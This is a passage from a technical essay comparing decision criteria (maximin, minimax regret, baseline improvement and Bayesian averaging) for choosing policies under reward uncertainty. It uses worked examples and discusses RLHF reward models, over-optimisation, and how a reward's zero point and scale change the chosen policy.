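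The subproblem takes the most computation because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, so exact solutions are practical only for small processes. Regan and Boutilier also tried a relaxation that lets these variables take fractional values. On random problems, its error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10%. But the relaxation can miss the most damaging reward, so the reported regret may be too low, and the developer no longer has a strict guarantee.

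### Learning about the reward one question at a time

Regan and Boutilier's experiments combined choosing a policy with asking questions about the reward. They generated 20 random processes, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. They drew a true reward function at random and placed random bounds around every entry. A simulated user then answered questions of the form "is this reward at least $b$?", with $b$ at the midpoint of the current interval, so each answer halved one interval.

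They computed policies by both criteria after every answer, and chose the questions in two ways. The first was to ask about the widest interval. The second was to weight each interval's width by how often the current policy visits the corresponding state and action. The regret version of this method also took into account how often the adversary's rival policy visits them.

Combining minimax regret with weighted questions worked best. It found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and after fewer than 100 it had reduced worst-case regret to zero, which proves the policy optimal. By then it had removed only about a third of the uncertainty, measured by the total width of the intervals. Minimax regret with widest-interval questions removed about 84% but lowered regret more slowly. With weighted questions, most rewards were never asked about, while a few important ones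 took up to eight questions each.

Except at the very start, this combination had a higher worst-case value than the maximin policies, even though maximin maximises worst-case value. This can't happen when both use the same ambiguity set. It happened here because the two criteria led to different questions, and the answers to the regret version's questions shrank the set in a way that raised the worst-case value more. The result is good evidence for using regret to choose questions, but it does not compare the decision rules by themselves.

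The widest-interval questions give a cleaner comparison because they don't depend on the current policy, so the answers are the same under both criteria. Regan and Boutilier report that the regret policies had a much smaller shortfall under the true reward than the maximin policies did. But that measure suits the regret rule, and the true rewards were drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary. A maximin policy plans for every reward to be at its lower bound at once, which almost never happened.

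A second test involved allocating computing resources between two servers with changing demand, a process with 90 states, ten actions and 900 unknown rewards. Worst-case regret, computed here with the relaxation, fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret version asked about 12% of the rewards, and the maximin version asked about 68%.

### What the hindsight benchmark knows

Regret depends on how much the benchmark knows. Under ex ante regret, the benchmark is the best decision for the true probability distribution, made before anyone sees the outcome. Under ex post regret, the benchmark is a clairvoyant who sees each outcome and picks the best decision for it. With $\ell(\theta,X)$ for the loss from decision $\theta$ when the outcome is $X$, Fiechtner and Blanchet write the two as

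$$\sup_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,X)] - \inf_{\beta}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\beta,X)]\Big\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ell(\theta,X) - \inf_{\beta}\ell(\beta,X)\Big]$$

where $P$ ranges over the plausible distributions. The only difference is whether the benchmark $\beta$ comes before or after the outcome.

Their example is a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.10, sells them at 2, and must order before knowing the day's demand. A missed sale costs 1.90 and an unsold paper 0.10, so a seller who knows the distribution of demand should order enough to meet it on 95% of days. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, that is about 116 papers. The seller's ex ante regret is then zero, since no other standing order earns more on average. But a clairvoyant who orders exactly what will sell each day earns about 2.06 more a day on average. The seller's ex post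 regret is therefore about 2.06, even though the seller could not have ordered better without knowing each day's demand.

In RLHF, a similar distinction arises when users differ. Suppose reward 1 describes half the users and reward 2 the other half. Always giving A earns an average of 5.5, the most any single policy can earn, so its ex ante regret is zero. Someone who knew each user's reward could give each user the better response and average 6, so always giving A has an ex post regret of 0.5. Ex ante regret is the relevant measure for a developer who must commit to one policy and can't tell the users apart.

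Bitar shows that when costs are linear, the worst-case expected ex post regret equals the expected regret under the reference distribution plus the size of the uncertainty times the distance from the chosen decision to the farthest allowed one. Growing uncertainty therefore pulls the decision towards the centre of the allowed set.

Fiechtner and Blanchet use ex ante regret. They compare three orders when the true demand may be any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 10 from the reference. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

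| Order | Papers | Lowest expected profit | Highest expected profit | Worst-case ex ante regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the reference demand | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Maximin | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

The maximin order's worst-case value is 1.02 higher than the regret order's, but its worst-case regret is 5.72 higher. Even the ordinary order, which doesn't account for uncertainty, has lower regret than the maximin order.

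The extreme prices help produce this result. A missed sale costs nineteen times as much as an unsold paper, so ordering too little is the worse mistake, and the regret order rises as uncertainty grows. Fiechtner and Blanchet find that the regret order can become more cautious instead when the wholesale price is higher. The maximin order becomes more cautious at any price.

### Losses that no policy could have avoided

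Perhaps the most persuasive argument for regret is that a policy isn't responsible for a loss that every available policy would have incurred, so that loss is no reason to prefer one policy to another. Regret subtracts the loss because the benchmark incurs it too. A worst-case value includes it, which can change the policy that maximin picks.

Sanabria (2026), in *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster*, gives an example with two plans for positioning vehicles before a disruption. Each plan has a cost in each of two possible states of the world. A storm then adds 1,000 to the cost of both plans in state 1.

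| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| A, with the storm | 1,002 | 1 | 1,002 | 1 |
| B, with the storm | 1,001 | 101 | 1,001 | 100 |

Minimising the worst-case cost selects A without the storm. With the storm, it selects B, which costs 1 less than A in state 1 and 100 more in state 2. The storm makes state 1 the worst case for both plans without changing the difference between them in either state. Minimax regret selects A with or without the storm. Sanabria proves more generally that a large enough common cost can make the worst-case rule choose as if the developer were certain of the distribution under which that cost is highest. The common cost does not change the choice if it is the same under every plausible distribution, or if one plan is best both before and after it is added.

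This argument works only if the numbers already measure what the developer cares about. A defender of maximin could reply that small savings matter more in a disaster, because someone who has already lost 1,000 may need the last unit badly. That can be true of money, but then money is the wrong scale. On a scale that measures how much each loss matters, the storm would no longer add the same amount to both plans, and regret would reflect the difference.

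Evidence from real disruptions is limited so far. Sanabria tested the approach on New York fleet data and two emergency-service events. In one of them, Storm Ida, the regret-based allocation moved units towards the boroughs the storm hit and cost less than an allocation based on historical averages. That comparison does not show how an allocation based on worst-case value would have performed.

### The charge of optimism

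Critics object that regret gives good scenarios as much weight as bad ones. Suppose a model can give a plain answer, which the proxy scores 5, or an ambitious one, which it scores 4. In a bad case the true rewards are 3 for the plain answer and 2 for the ambitious one, and in a good case they are 5 and 9. The plain answer is better on the proxy and in the bad case. But its worst-case regret is 4, compared with 1 for the ambitious answer, so minimax regret selects the ambitious one. If the policy can randomize between the two, minimax regret has it give the ambitious answer four times in five.

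Kurtz and van Parys call regret "inherently optimistic" for this reason. In their example, a planner must place a hub, and each customer's cost is the squared distance to it. If the distribution of customers is known, the best place is their average location. When it is uncertain, minimax regret puts the hub at the centre of all the places where that average could be. If customers could be anywhere, this centre is the predicted average, so the rule offers no protection however unreliable the prediction is. If they can live only in certain places, the centre may shift. In the instance they work out, the regret hub had a higher worst-case cost than the ordinary hub at every level of prediction error, including zero.

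Fiechtner and Blanchet prove a closely related result but draw the opposite conclusion. For quadratic losses with a unique best decision, the ordinary decision minimises worst-case regret at any level of uncertainty (for Wasserstein distances of order 2 or higher). They take this to show when a planner can safely ignore robustness. They answer the charge of optimism by arguing that, with lopsided payoffs, a decision should move towards whichever side has more at stake. In their newsvendor table, the regret order's lowest profit is below the ordinary order's (166.55 against 167.36), which is the behaviour that the critics dislike. However, the regret order roughly halves the worst-case regret, from 6.04 to 3.07.

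The seriousness of the objection depends on how carefully the ambiguity set was drawn. If the good scenario is a real possibility, missing a gain of 4 is as bad as suffering a loss of 4, and a decision rule should count it. However, developers often widen the set for protection and may admit generous rewards that they don't believe. These rewards usually don't affect the maximin choice, but they pull the minimax-regret policy toward the responses they score highly. If A scored 1,000 instead of 10 under reward 1 in the two-response example, minimax regret would choose A with probability $996/997$. This is a danger in RLHF because over-optimisation comes largely from overrated responses, and including an absurdly high score for some strange answer in the set pushes the minimax-regret policy toward producing that answer.

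Kurtz and van Parys propose a remedy called GARO, which changes the benchmark. Let $W(x,\delta)$ be the highest cost of decision $x$ when the prediction may be wrong by up to $\delta$. Their adversarial regret is

$$A(x,\delta) = W(x,\delta) - \min_{x'} W(x',\delta)$$

The benchmark here is the decision with the best worst-case value when the maximum size of the error is known but the true reward is not. GARO picks the decision with the smallest $\alpha$ for which $A(x,\delta) \le \alpha\,\phi(\delta)$ at every $\delta$ in a chosen range. The function $\phi$ sets how much slack to allow as the error grows. If $\phi$ is constant, the decision is never more than a fixed amount worse than the benchmark at any error level in the range. Of the plain and ambitious answers, GARO picks the plain one because it is best both when the proxy is exact and when all three cases are possible. GARO does not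 guarantee that $\alpha$ will be small.

Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO on a problem of buying enough of 50 goods to reach a required total weight when prices are uncertain. Across 25 combinations of problems and simulated data sets, with normally distributed prices, most versions of GARO balanced average and worst-case cost better than the alternatives. The regret rule either reproduced the ordinary decision or did so badly that they left it off their plot. They could not compute the regret rule exactly, so they approximated it using only the past price records that fell inside the ambiguity set, and the smallest sets contained none. The worst-case rule also did worse when they restricted it in the same way, so the approximation may explain at least some of the regret rule's poor results.

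GARO also lacks the property that made regret attractive in Sanabria's example. It compares two worst cases, which may occur in different states, so a cost that both plans share in one state no longer cancels. Suppose the planner predicts state 1 but allows for any error, and $\phi$ is constant. Before the storm, A's adversarial regret is at most 1 and B's reaches 99, so GARO picks A. After the storm adds 1,000 to the cost of both plans in state 1, B has the lower worst-case cost at every level of error. GARO then picks B, although B still costs 100 more than A in state 2.

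## Two other standards: a fixed reference policy and an average over rewards

Worst-case value and worst-case regret fit one template. For each reward $r$, subtract a benchmark $b(r)$ from the policy's value, then choose the policy whose lowest result is highest:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal U}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-b(r)\big]$$

Setting $b(r)=0$ gives maximin, and setting $b(r)=\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')$ gives minimax regret. Some researchers prefer a third benchmark, $b(r)=J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reference policy's value under the same reward. Others replace the minimum over rewards with an average, in which case the benchmark no longer affects which policy is optimal.

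### Never worse than the starting model

Suppose the reference policy in the two-response example gives A and B equally often. It earns 7 under reward 1 and 1.5 under reward 2. Maximin always chooses B, which earns only 4 under reward 1, and minimax regret's 6/7 mixture earns only 1.14 under reward 2. Either rule can therefore leave users worse off than the reference policy would.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, write for organisations that would find this unacceptable, such as a hospital or company whose managers won't replace a working strategy with an untested one. They look for the policy with the largest improvement over the current strategy that holds under every plausible model. The current strategy improves on itself by exactly 0 whatever the truth is, so the best guaranteed improvement is never negative. If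 the truth lies in the ambiguity set, the chosen policy does at least as well as the old one. (Their uncertainty concerns how a system responds to actions. They call the extension to rewards straightforward.)

The order of the subtraction and the minimum matters. A common safety test compares the new policy's lowest value with the old policy's highest value, even though these may occur under different models. In one of the paper's examples, both policies pass through a poorly understood part of the system. The new policy earns 11 if that part turns out well and −9 if it turns out badly, while the old one earns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but the common test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. Subtracting the old policy's value under each model before taking the minimum removes the shared uncertainty, as it removed the effect of the storm in Sanabria's example.

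With uncertain rewards, this criterion is also easier to compute than minimax regret. The rival policy is fixed, so the adversary chooses only a reward. (Petrik and colleagues prove that their own problem is NP-hard, but there the adversary chooses how the system moves.)

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the idea relative pessimism, and maximin's version absolute pessimism. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. In their method, ATAC, a critic assigns a value $f$ to every action in every situation. It chooses $f$ to minimise

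$$\big(\text{new policy's advantage over the recorded one, according to } f\big) \;+\; \beta\,\big(\text{conflict between } f \text{ and the data}\big)$$

and the policy then tries to make that advantage as large as possible.

The critic's estimate of a new policy's advantage is never above the true advantage, because the policy's true values are consistent with the data and so are among those the critic minimizes over. The recorded policy's advantage over itself is 0 for every $f$, so the largest estimate is at least 0, and the policy with that estimate is guaranteed a true advantage of at least 0.

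The argument holds for every $\beta \ge 0$, provided that the critic can represent the true values and the class of policies includes the recorded one. This is useful because $\beta$ is hard to tune without trying policies out. At $\beta = 0$ the critic does not use the recorded rewards and the method imitates past behaviour, which is safe but brings no improvement. With limited data, the guarantee holds up to an error that shrinks as the data set grows, if $\beta$ grows more slowly than the data set.

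Cheng and colleagues compared ATAC with a version that uses absolute pessimism on 24 data sets of simulated control tasks, tuning $\beta$ separately for each method and data set. At the end of training, ATAC had the higher median score on 17 data sets and the lower on five. On one data set from a hopping robot, ATAC beat the recorded policy for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism beat it only for a narrow range of values.

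On the eight data sets labelled "human" or "cloned", however, ATAC always scored below the recorded policy, once with 53 points against 208. None of the other methods Cheng and colleagues tested beat the recorded policy on these data sets either. They suspect that their class of policies could not reproduce the recorded behaviour, which would violate a condition of the guarantee. RLHF meets that condition automatically because training starts from the reference policy.

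Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the criterion to rewards learned from comparisons. Their ambiguity set contains every reward function that explains the recorded choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one. They subtract a reference value for a different reason, which is that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover well, which is a stronger guarantee than doing no harm. The optimisation is hard in general, and for practical use they suggest replacing the set's strict limits with a penalty.

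### When training does not move

The price of the guarantee is easy to see in the two-response example. For a policy that gives A with probability $p$, the improvement over the half-and-half reference is

$$(4+6p)-7 = 6\big(p-\tfrac12\big) \ \text{ under reward 1,} \qquad (2-p)-1.5 = \tfrac12-p \ \text{ under reward 2.}$$

Raising $p$ above one half causes a loss under reward 2, and lowering it below one half causes a loss under reward 1. The reference is therefore the only policy with no possible loss, so training changes nothing. Always giving A would have gained 3 under reward 1 and lost 0.5 under reward 2, but the criterion rejects any possible loss. Training leaves the policy unchanged in this way whatever probability the reference gives to A.

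There is a general condition behind this. If the ambiguity set is convex and the developer may mix policies, the minimax theorem lets the two players move in either order:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\,\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \;=\; \min_{r}\,\big[\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the reference policy's smallest regret under any reward in the set. So if one plausible reward makes the reference policy optimal, no other policy is guaranteed to improve on it. The example's two rewards don't form a convex set, but adding their weighted averages makes it convex without changing the left-hand side. The average with weight 1/7 on reward 1 and 6/7 on reward 2 scores both responses at 16/7, so every policy is optimal under it. A wide ambiguity set around a reward model will often contain such a reward, because it only has to be wide enough to include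 one that scores all responses equally.

The stalemate need not extend to every prompt. If each prompt has its own ambiguity set, the policy can change on prompts where all the plausible rewards favour the same change and stay put on the rest. Petrik and colleagues want this mixture of old and new. In their tests on a simulated customer website, with little data, their approximate method improved on the old strategy more than the alternatives did, while a policy that trusted the estimated model could do much worse than the old strategy. (The approximation assumes that the model is exact for the old strategy's own actions.)

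Having more options can also make a guaranteed gain possible. In another of their examples, the old strategy earns 2 in one scenario and 1 in the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Neither alternative guarantees a gain on its own, but using each half the time earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 better in both scenarios.

Still, the criterion makes the result depend on the starting policy. Two developers facing the same two rewards would each keep the policy they began with, even if one began with always A and the other with always B. That is reasonable if the developers have some reason to trust the starting model, but it is harder to defend when they are using RLHF because a language model's answers aren't good enough. Wang and colleagues similarly object that methods that keep a policy close to its reference, including KL penalties, can suppress valuable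 improvement.

### Averaging removes the dispute

Now suppose the developer can put a probability on each reward. Averaging over rewards is an old idea, and Wald himself worked on it alongside maximin, according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026). The expected regret of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')\Big]-\mathbb{E}_r\big[J_r(\pi)\big]$$

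The first term on the right doesn't contain $\pi$, so the policy that minimises expected regret is the one that maximises expected value.

The proof works for any benchmark that depends only on the reward, including the value of the reference policy. With equal probabilities on the two rewards, the example gives:

| Policy | Expected value | Expected regret | Expected improvement over half-and-half |
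|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Half A, half B | 4.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Always B | 3 | 3 | −1.25 |

All three columns rank the policies in the same order. In every row, expected value and expected regret add up to 6, the constant term in the proof. The "always A" policy is best on average, and no mixture does better because expected value is linear in $p$.

The choice between value and regret therefore doesn't matter to anyone willing to average over rewards. It matters only under a criterion that gives bad cases extra weight, because subtracting a benchmark can change which rewards count as the bad cases. Always A has its lowest value and its highest regret under reward 2. Always B also has its lowest value under reward 2, but its highest regret occurs under reward 1.

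### Between the average and the tail

A developer may want good average performance and some protection as well. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a method, BROIL, that combines them. It starts from a probability distribution over reward functions and any measure $\psi(\pi,r)$ of how well a policy does under a reward, and it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi,r)\big] + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi,r)\big]$$

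CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst cases, which are the worst 5% when $\alpha = 0.95$. At $w = 1$ the developer cares only about the overall average, and at $w = 0$ only about CVaR. For a finite sample of reward functions and a small decision process, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

Brown and colleagues try two measures, the policy's value and its improvement over a demonstrator whose behaviour the system has watched. They call the second measure baseline regret. Regret against the policy that is best in hindsight would also fit into the formula.

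In the two-response example with equal probabilities, the worst 5% is the less favourable reward. Once the probability of A is high, raising it further increases the average at a rate of 2.5 and lowers the worst case at a rate of 1. This is worth doing when $2.5w > 1-w$, or $w > 2/7$, and all three measures then give always A. Below 2/7, value gives always B, improvement stays at half-and-half, and regret gives A six times in seven. The choice of benchmark therefore matters here only for a developer who puts more than 5/7 of the weight on the tail.

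The paper's first experiment concerns an ageing machine. In each of four stages of wear, the owner can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing. Doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 cost functions and used the worst 1% as the tail. With $w=1$ the policy never replaced parts, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. With $w=0$ it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two stages before it. Policies with $w$ between 0 and 1 gave up a little expected return for much better results in the tail.

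The second experiment compares the two measures. In a small grid of white and red cells, a single demonstration kept to white cells on its way to the exit. It didn't show how bad red cells were, or whether to take a short cut through them from a corner the demonstrator never visited. The experiment again used 2,000 sampled rewards, this time consistent with the demonstration, and a 5% tail. With $w=0$, the policy based on value cut through one red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and the short cut crossed fewer of them. The policy based on improvement avoided red cells altogether, because a penalty on white cells would also lower the demonstrator's value and largely cancel out, while a large penalty on red cells would lower only the value of a new policy that crossed them. As $w$ rose, the policy based on improvement also took the short cut.

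BROIL had better average and tail results than two earlier methods, one that ignored risk and one that planned for the worst reward. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the distribution of rewards that BROIL had optimised for, which gave it a large advantage. The experiment is better evidence of how the two measures differ than of BROIL doing well when the distribution misses the true reward.

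*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later brought BROIL closer to RLHF by training with policy gradients. It reports better results than Bayesian REX in a test that starts from ambiguous preferences between demonstrations. Bayesian REX learns a distribution over rewards from preferences and then optimises the average.

### Where the probabilities come from

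Averaging over rewards requires probabilities that someone is willing to defend. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) accepts averaging when a decision-maker has a credible prior, but argues that real decision-makers often lack one and that the choice of prior affects the decision. When there is no credible prior, it recommends judging decisions by their maximum regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes the same distinction: average if a distribution is credible, and otherwise look for an action that works uniformly well, which can mean either maximin or minimax regret.

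One reply is that a rough prior is often enough. In the two-response example, averaging selects A whenever the probability of reward 2 is below 6/7. A developer who can't say whether that probability is 10% or 70% can still choose A. The exact probability matters only near 6/7, where the two responses have nearly the same expected value.

Another reply is that a choice can imply a probability even if the developer declines to name one. Always giving B is best on average only if reward 2 has a probability of at least 6/7. The 6/7 mixture is best on average only if the probability is exactly 6/7, where A and B tie. If A scored 1,000 under reward 1, minimax regret would pick a mixture that is best on average only at a probability of 996/997. The developer would then be acting like someone almost sure of reward 2, despite having learned nothing new about which reward is true. A supporter of minimax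 regret can answer that the rule expresses no belief and only limits the shortfall. But anyone who finds 996/997 absurd as a belief has a reason to doubt that choice.

Averaging over rewards uses only the mean of the distribution, so if that mean is the proxy reward, averaging reproduces ordinary RLHF, including its over-optimisation. Averaging makes the policy more careful only if the developer expects a doubtful response's true reward to be lower than its proxy score.

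That can happen with the independent normal noise from the first section. Let the true scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise have variance $v$. Given a proxy score $\hat r$, the expected true score is $\hat r/(1+v)$. A response with a proxy score of 4 and $v=3$ has an expected true score of 1, while one with a proxy score of 2 and $v=1/3$ has an expected true score of 1.5. Maximizing the average therefore selects the second response, even without an adversary, because its proxy score is less noisy.

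With no relevant comparisons, $v$ is in effect infinite and the expected score is whatever the developer assumed at the start. This is the case for rare responses, such as the harmful answer with the cat emojis. If the prior treats unfamiliar answers as probably poor, averaging keeps the policy away from them, but that protection comes from the developer's assumption, not the data.

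## The zero and the scale of a reward

So far, the criteria have used the scores in the two-response example as given. Maximin treats reward 2 as the worst case for B because B's score of 2 under that reward is lower than its score of 4 under reward 1. But in RLHF the scores come from people's choices between responses, and those choices don't fully determine the numbers.

### What comparisons leave open

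Add a constant $k$ to the reward of every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)+k}}{e^{r(x,y_1)+k}+e^{r(x,y_2)+k}} \;=\; \frac{e^{k}\,e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{k}\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)} \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The factor $e^k$ cancels, so comparisons cannot identify $k$, however many there are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. If a set of scores for a prompt fits the choice probabilities exactly, it is unique up to an additive constant, according to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026).

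Ordinary RLHF can ignore the constant. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that a term depending only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, $e^{k/\lambda}$, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The constant matters when a developer compares a policy's value under one reward with its value under another, as maximin requires.

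### Twenty points that no comparison can detect

Adding 20 to both scores under reward 2 gives A 21 and B 22. A person with this reward still prefers B about 73% of the time. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ now has an expected score of $22-p$ under reward 2, and still $4+6p$ under reward 1. The worst case is now reward 1 for every $p$, and $4+6p$ is largest at $p=1$, so maximin switches from always giving B to always giving A.

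Regret stays the same because the value of the best policy in hindsight also rises by 20. Regret under reward 2 is still $22-(22-p)=p$, and the minimax-regret policy still gives A six times in seven.

Smaller shifts can make maximin mix A and B. If the developer adds $k$ to reward 2, the two values are equal when $4+6p = 2+k-p$, or $p=(k-2)/7$. Maximin always gives B when $k$ is at most 2, always gives A when $k$ is at least 9, and gives A with probability $(k-2)/7$ otherwise. The developer can therefore get any probability of A by choosing $k$, and the shifted reward will fit the comparison data just as well.

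Maximin can't rank policies if a developer tries to stay neutral by admitting every shift of the reward. The ambiguity set then contains $r-k$ for every reward $r$ in it and every constant $k$. Since $J_{r-k}(\pi) = J_r(\pi)-k$, every policy's worst-case value is $-\infty$.

Limiting the shifts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each score may differ from the proxy by up to $\delta$. The worst reward for any policy is then the proxy with $\delta$ taken off every score. This is a pure shift, so maximin picks the same policy as a developer who believes the proxy outright. A pure shift does nothing for the regret adversary, who instead raises a rival response by $\delta$ and lowers the others by $\delta$. With proxy scores of 3 and 2 and $\delta=1$, the better response's lead could be anything from $-1$ to 3, and minimax regret gives that response three times in four. (Wang and colleagues use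 the sum of the changes as their distance, which makes a uniform shift expensive when there are many responses.)

Ensembles have the same problem. Two reward models could agree on every comparison while one scores all the responses to some prompt 20 points lower. The minimum of the two then always comes from the lower model, and the other has no effect. Unless developers first put the models on a common zero, part of the ensemble's apparent caution comes from arbitrary offsets produced in training.

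### Where each criterion puts the zero

In the previous section's template, each criterion subtracts a benchmark $b(r)$ from the policy's value before taking the minimum over $r$. A policy's probabilities sum to one, so this is the same as subtracting $b(r)$ from every score:

$$J_r(\pi)-b(r) \;=\; J_{\,r-b(r)}(\pi)$$

The three criteria are therefore all forms of maximin, and they differ in where they set each reward's zero. Worst-case value keeps the original zero, the reference criterion sets it at the reference policy's value, and minimax regret sets it at the best value achievable if that reward had been known in advance.

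Adding $k$ to a reward raises the value of every policy by $k$. This doesn't affect the criterion if the benchmark rises by the same amount, $b(r+k)=b(r)+k$. The reference policy's value and the hindsight-best value both satisfy this condition, but a benchmark fixed at zero, as in plain maximin, doesn't. John Milnor made a similar condition one of his axioms for choice under ignorance. The score of the worst response also satisfies it, so the condition counts against plain maximin but doesn't leave regret as the only option.

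In the two-response example, only the position of one zero relative to the other matters, and the formula $p=(k-2)/7$ covers every case.

| Zero of each reward | Equivalent shift $k$ of reward 2 | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the worse response | 3 | 1/7 |
| Value of the half-and-half reference | 5.5 | 1/2 |
| Score of the better response | 8 | 6/7 |

Minimax regret, for instance, lines up the best scores, 10 and 2, which amounts to adding 8 to reward 2.

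A developer can make the worse response the zero without intending to. Suppose the developer assumes that no score is below 0 and allows every shift in the rewards that keeps to this floor. The adversary lowers each reward until its worse response scores 0. Maximin then gives A one time in seven, so what looks like a harmless technical assumption determines the policy.

### How RLHF theory picks a zero

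Theorists encountered the free constant when they tried to make RLHF pessimistic. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, model the reward as a weighted sum of a response's numerical features, with unknown weights $\theta$. They construct a problem with four responses in which optimizing for the best-fitting weights leaves an average shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make. With high probability, a pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

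Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method requires a fixed zero for the reward. Suppose one response has features $(1,1)$ and another has $(1,0)$. Their rewards are $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $\theta_1$. We can learn about $\theta_2$, the difference between them, from comparisons, but not about $\theta_1$, which adds equally to both. The worst-case reward of either response can then be arbitrarily low. Zhu and colleagues solve this by subtracting a reference vector from the features before they take the minimum. If that vector is $(1,0)$, the rewards become $\theta_2$ and 0, and the data can bound both. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

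They also remark that subtracting a constant vector changes only the guarantee, not the resulting policy. That is right for fixed weights, but the policy can change when it is chosen to maximize the worst-case reward. Suppose the estimate of $\theta_2$ is 0.5, with a margin of error of 1. If the zero is at the $(1,0)$ response, that response has a reward of 0, and the $(1,1)$ response loses because its worst-case reward is $0.5-1=-0.5$. If the zero is at the $(1,1)$ response, the $(1,0)$ response has a worst-case reward of $-0.5-1=-1.5$, so the $(1,1)$ response wins. When the data are inconclusive, whichever response serves as the zero wins, much as the reference criterion keeps the starting policy.

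Zhan and colleagues subtract a reference value for the same reason, and they recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each comparison as the reference. They call the similarity to Cheng and colleagues' method superficial because the motives differ, but a subtraction inside the minimum affects the choice of policy in the same way whatever the motive.

Another way to remove the free constant is to require the scores to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does to obtain a unique solution. This is harmless for estimating preferences, but applying maximin to the centred scores makes the average score the benchmark. That average is the value of a policy that picks every response equally often. In the two-response example, maximin then picks A half the time and B half the time. Lee and colleagues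 instead subtract each prompt's average score under the reference policy, which is the benchmark the reference criterion uses.

The subtraction also changes the penalty for relying on responses that the data cover poorly. Wang and colleagues analyse an ambiguity set that allows larger errors on rarer responses. For worst-case value, the penalty is proportional to the policy's largest ratio of probability to data coverage. If a policy gives a response 30% of the time and that response has 1% of the coverage, the ratio is 30. For regret, the ratio instead uses the difference between the policy's probability and a rival's. If the rival gives the same response 29% of the time, the ratio falls to 1, because the same error would affect both policies. But the bound on regret isn't always smaller, because it has to cover every rival that is best under some plausible reward, including rivals that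 favour other poorly covered responses.

Even when a reward has an obvious zero, as accuracy does, caution can be a reason to subtract a baseline. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers how many responses to draw in best-of-$n$ sampling. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, accuracy could peak and then fall as $n$ grew, while the proxy score kept rising. One of the paper's rules picks the $n$ with the highest estimated accuracy. The other computes a lower confidence bound on each $n$'s improvement in accuracy over a single draw and picks the $n$ with the highest bound, or goes back to a single draw if no bound is positive. With enough data, both rules reach the best accuracy among the candidates, but only the second comes with a no-harm guarantee.

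### The unit of measurement

Subtracting a benchmark does not change a reward's unit, and minimax regret depends on that unit. As in the job-training example, the minimax-regret mixture depends on the gaps between the options. Here the gaps between the two responses are 6 and 1. Dividing each reward by its range makes both gaps equal 1 and the regrets $1-p$ and $p$, so the minimax-regret policy then gives A half the time.

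| Criterion | Probability of A, as given | After adding 20 to reward 2 | After dividing each reward by its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst-case regret | 6/7 | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Improvement over half-and-half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average, equal probabilities | 1 | 1 | any |

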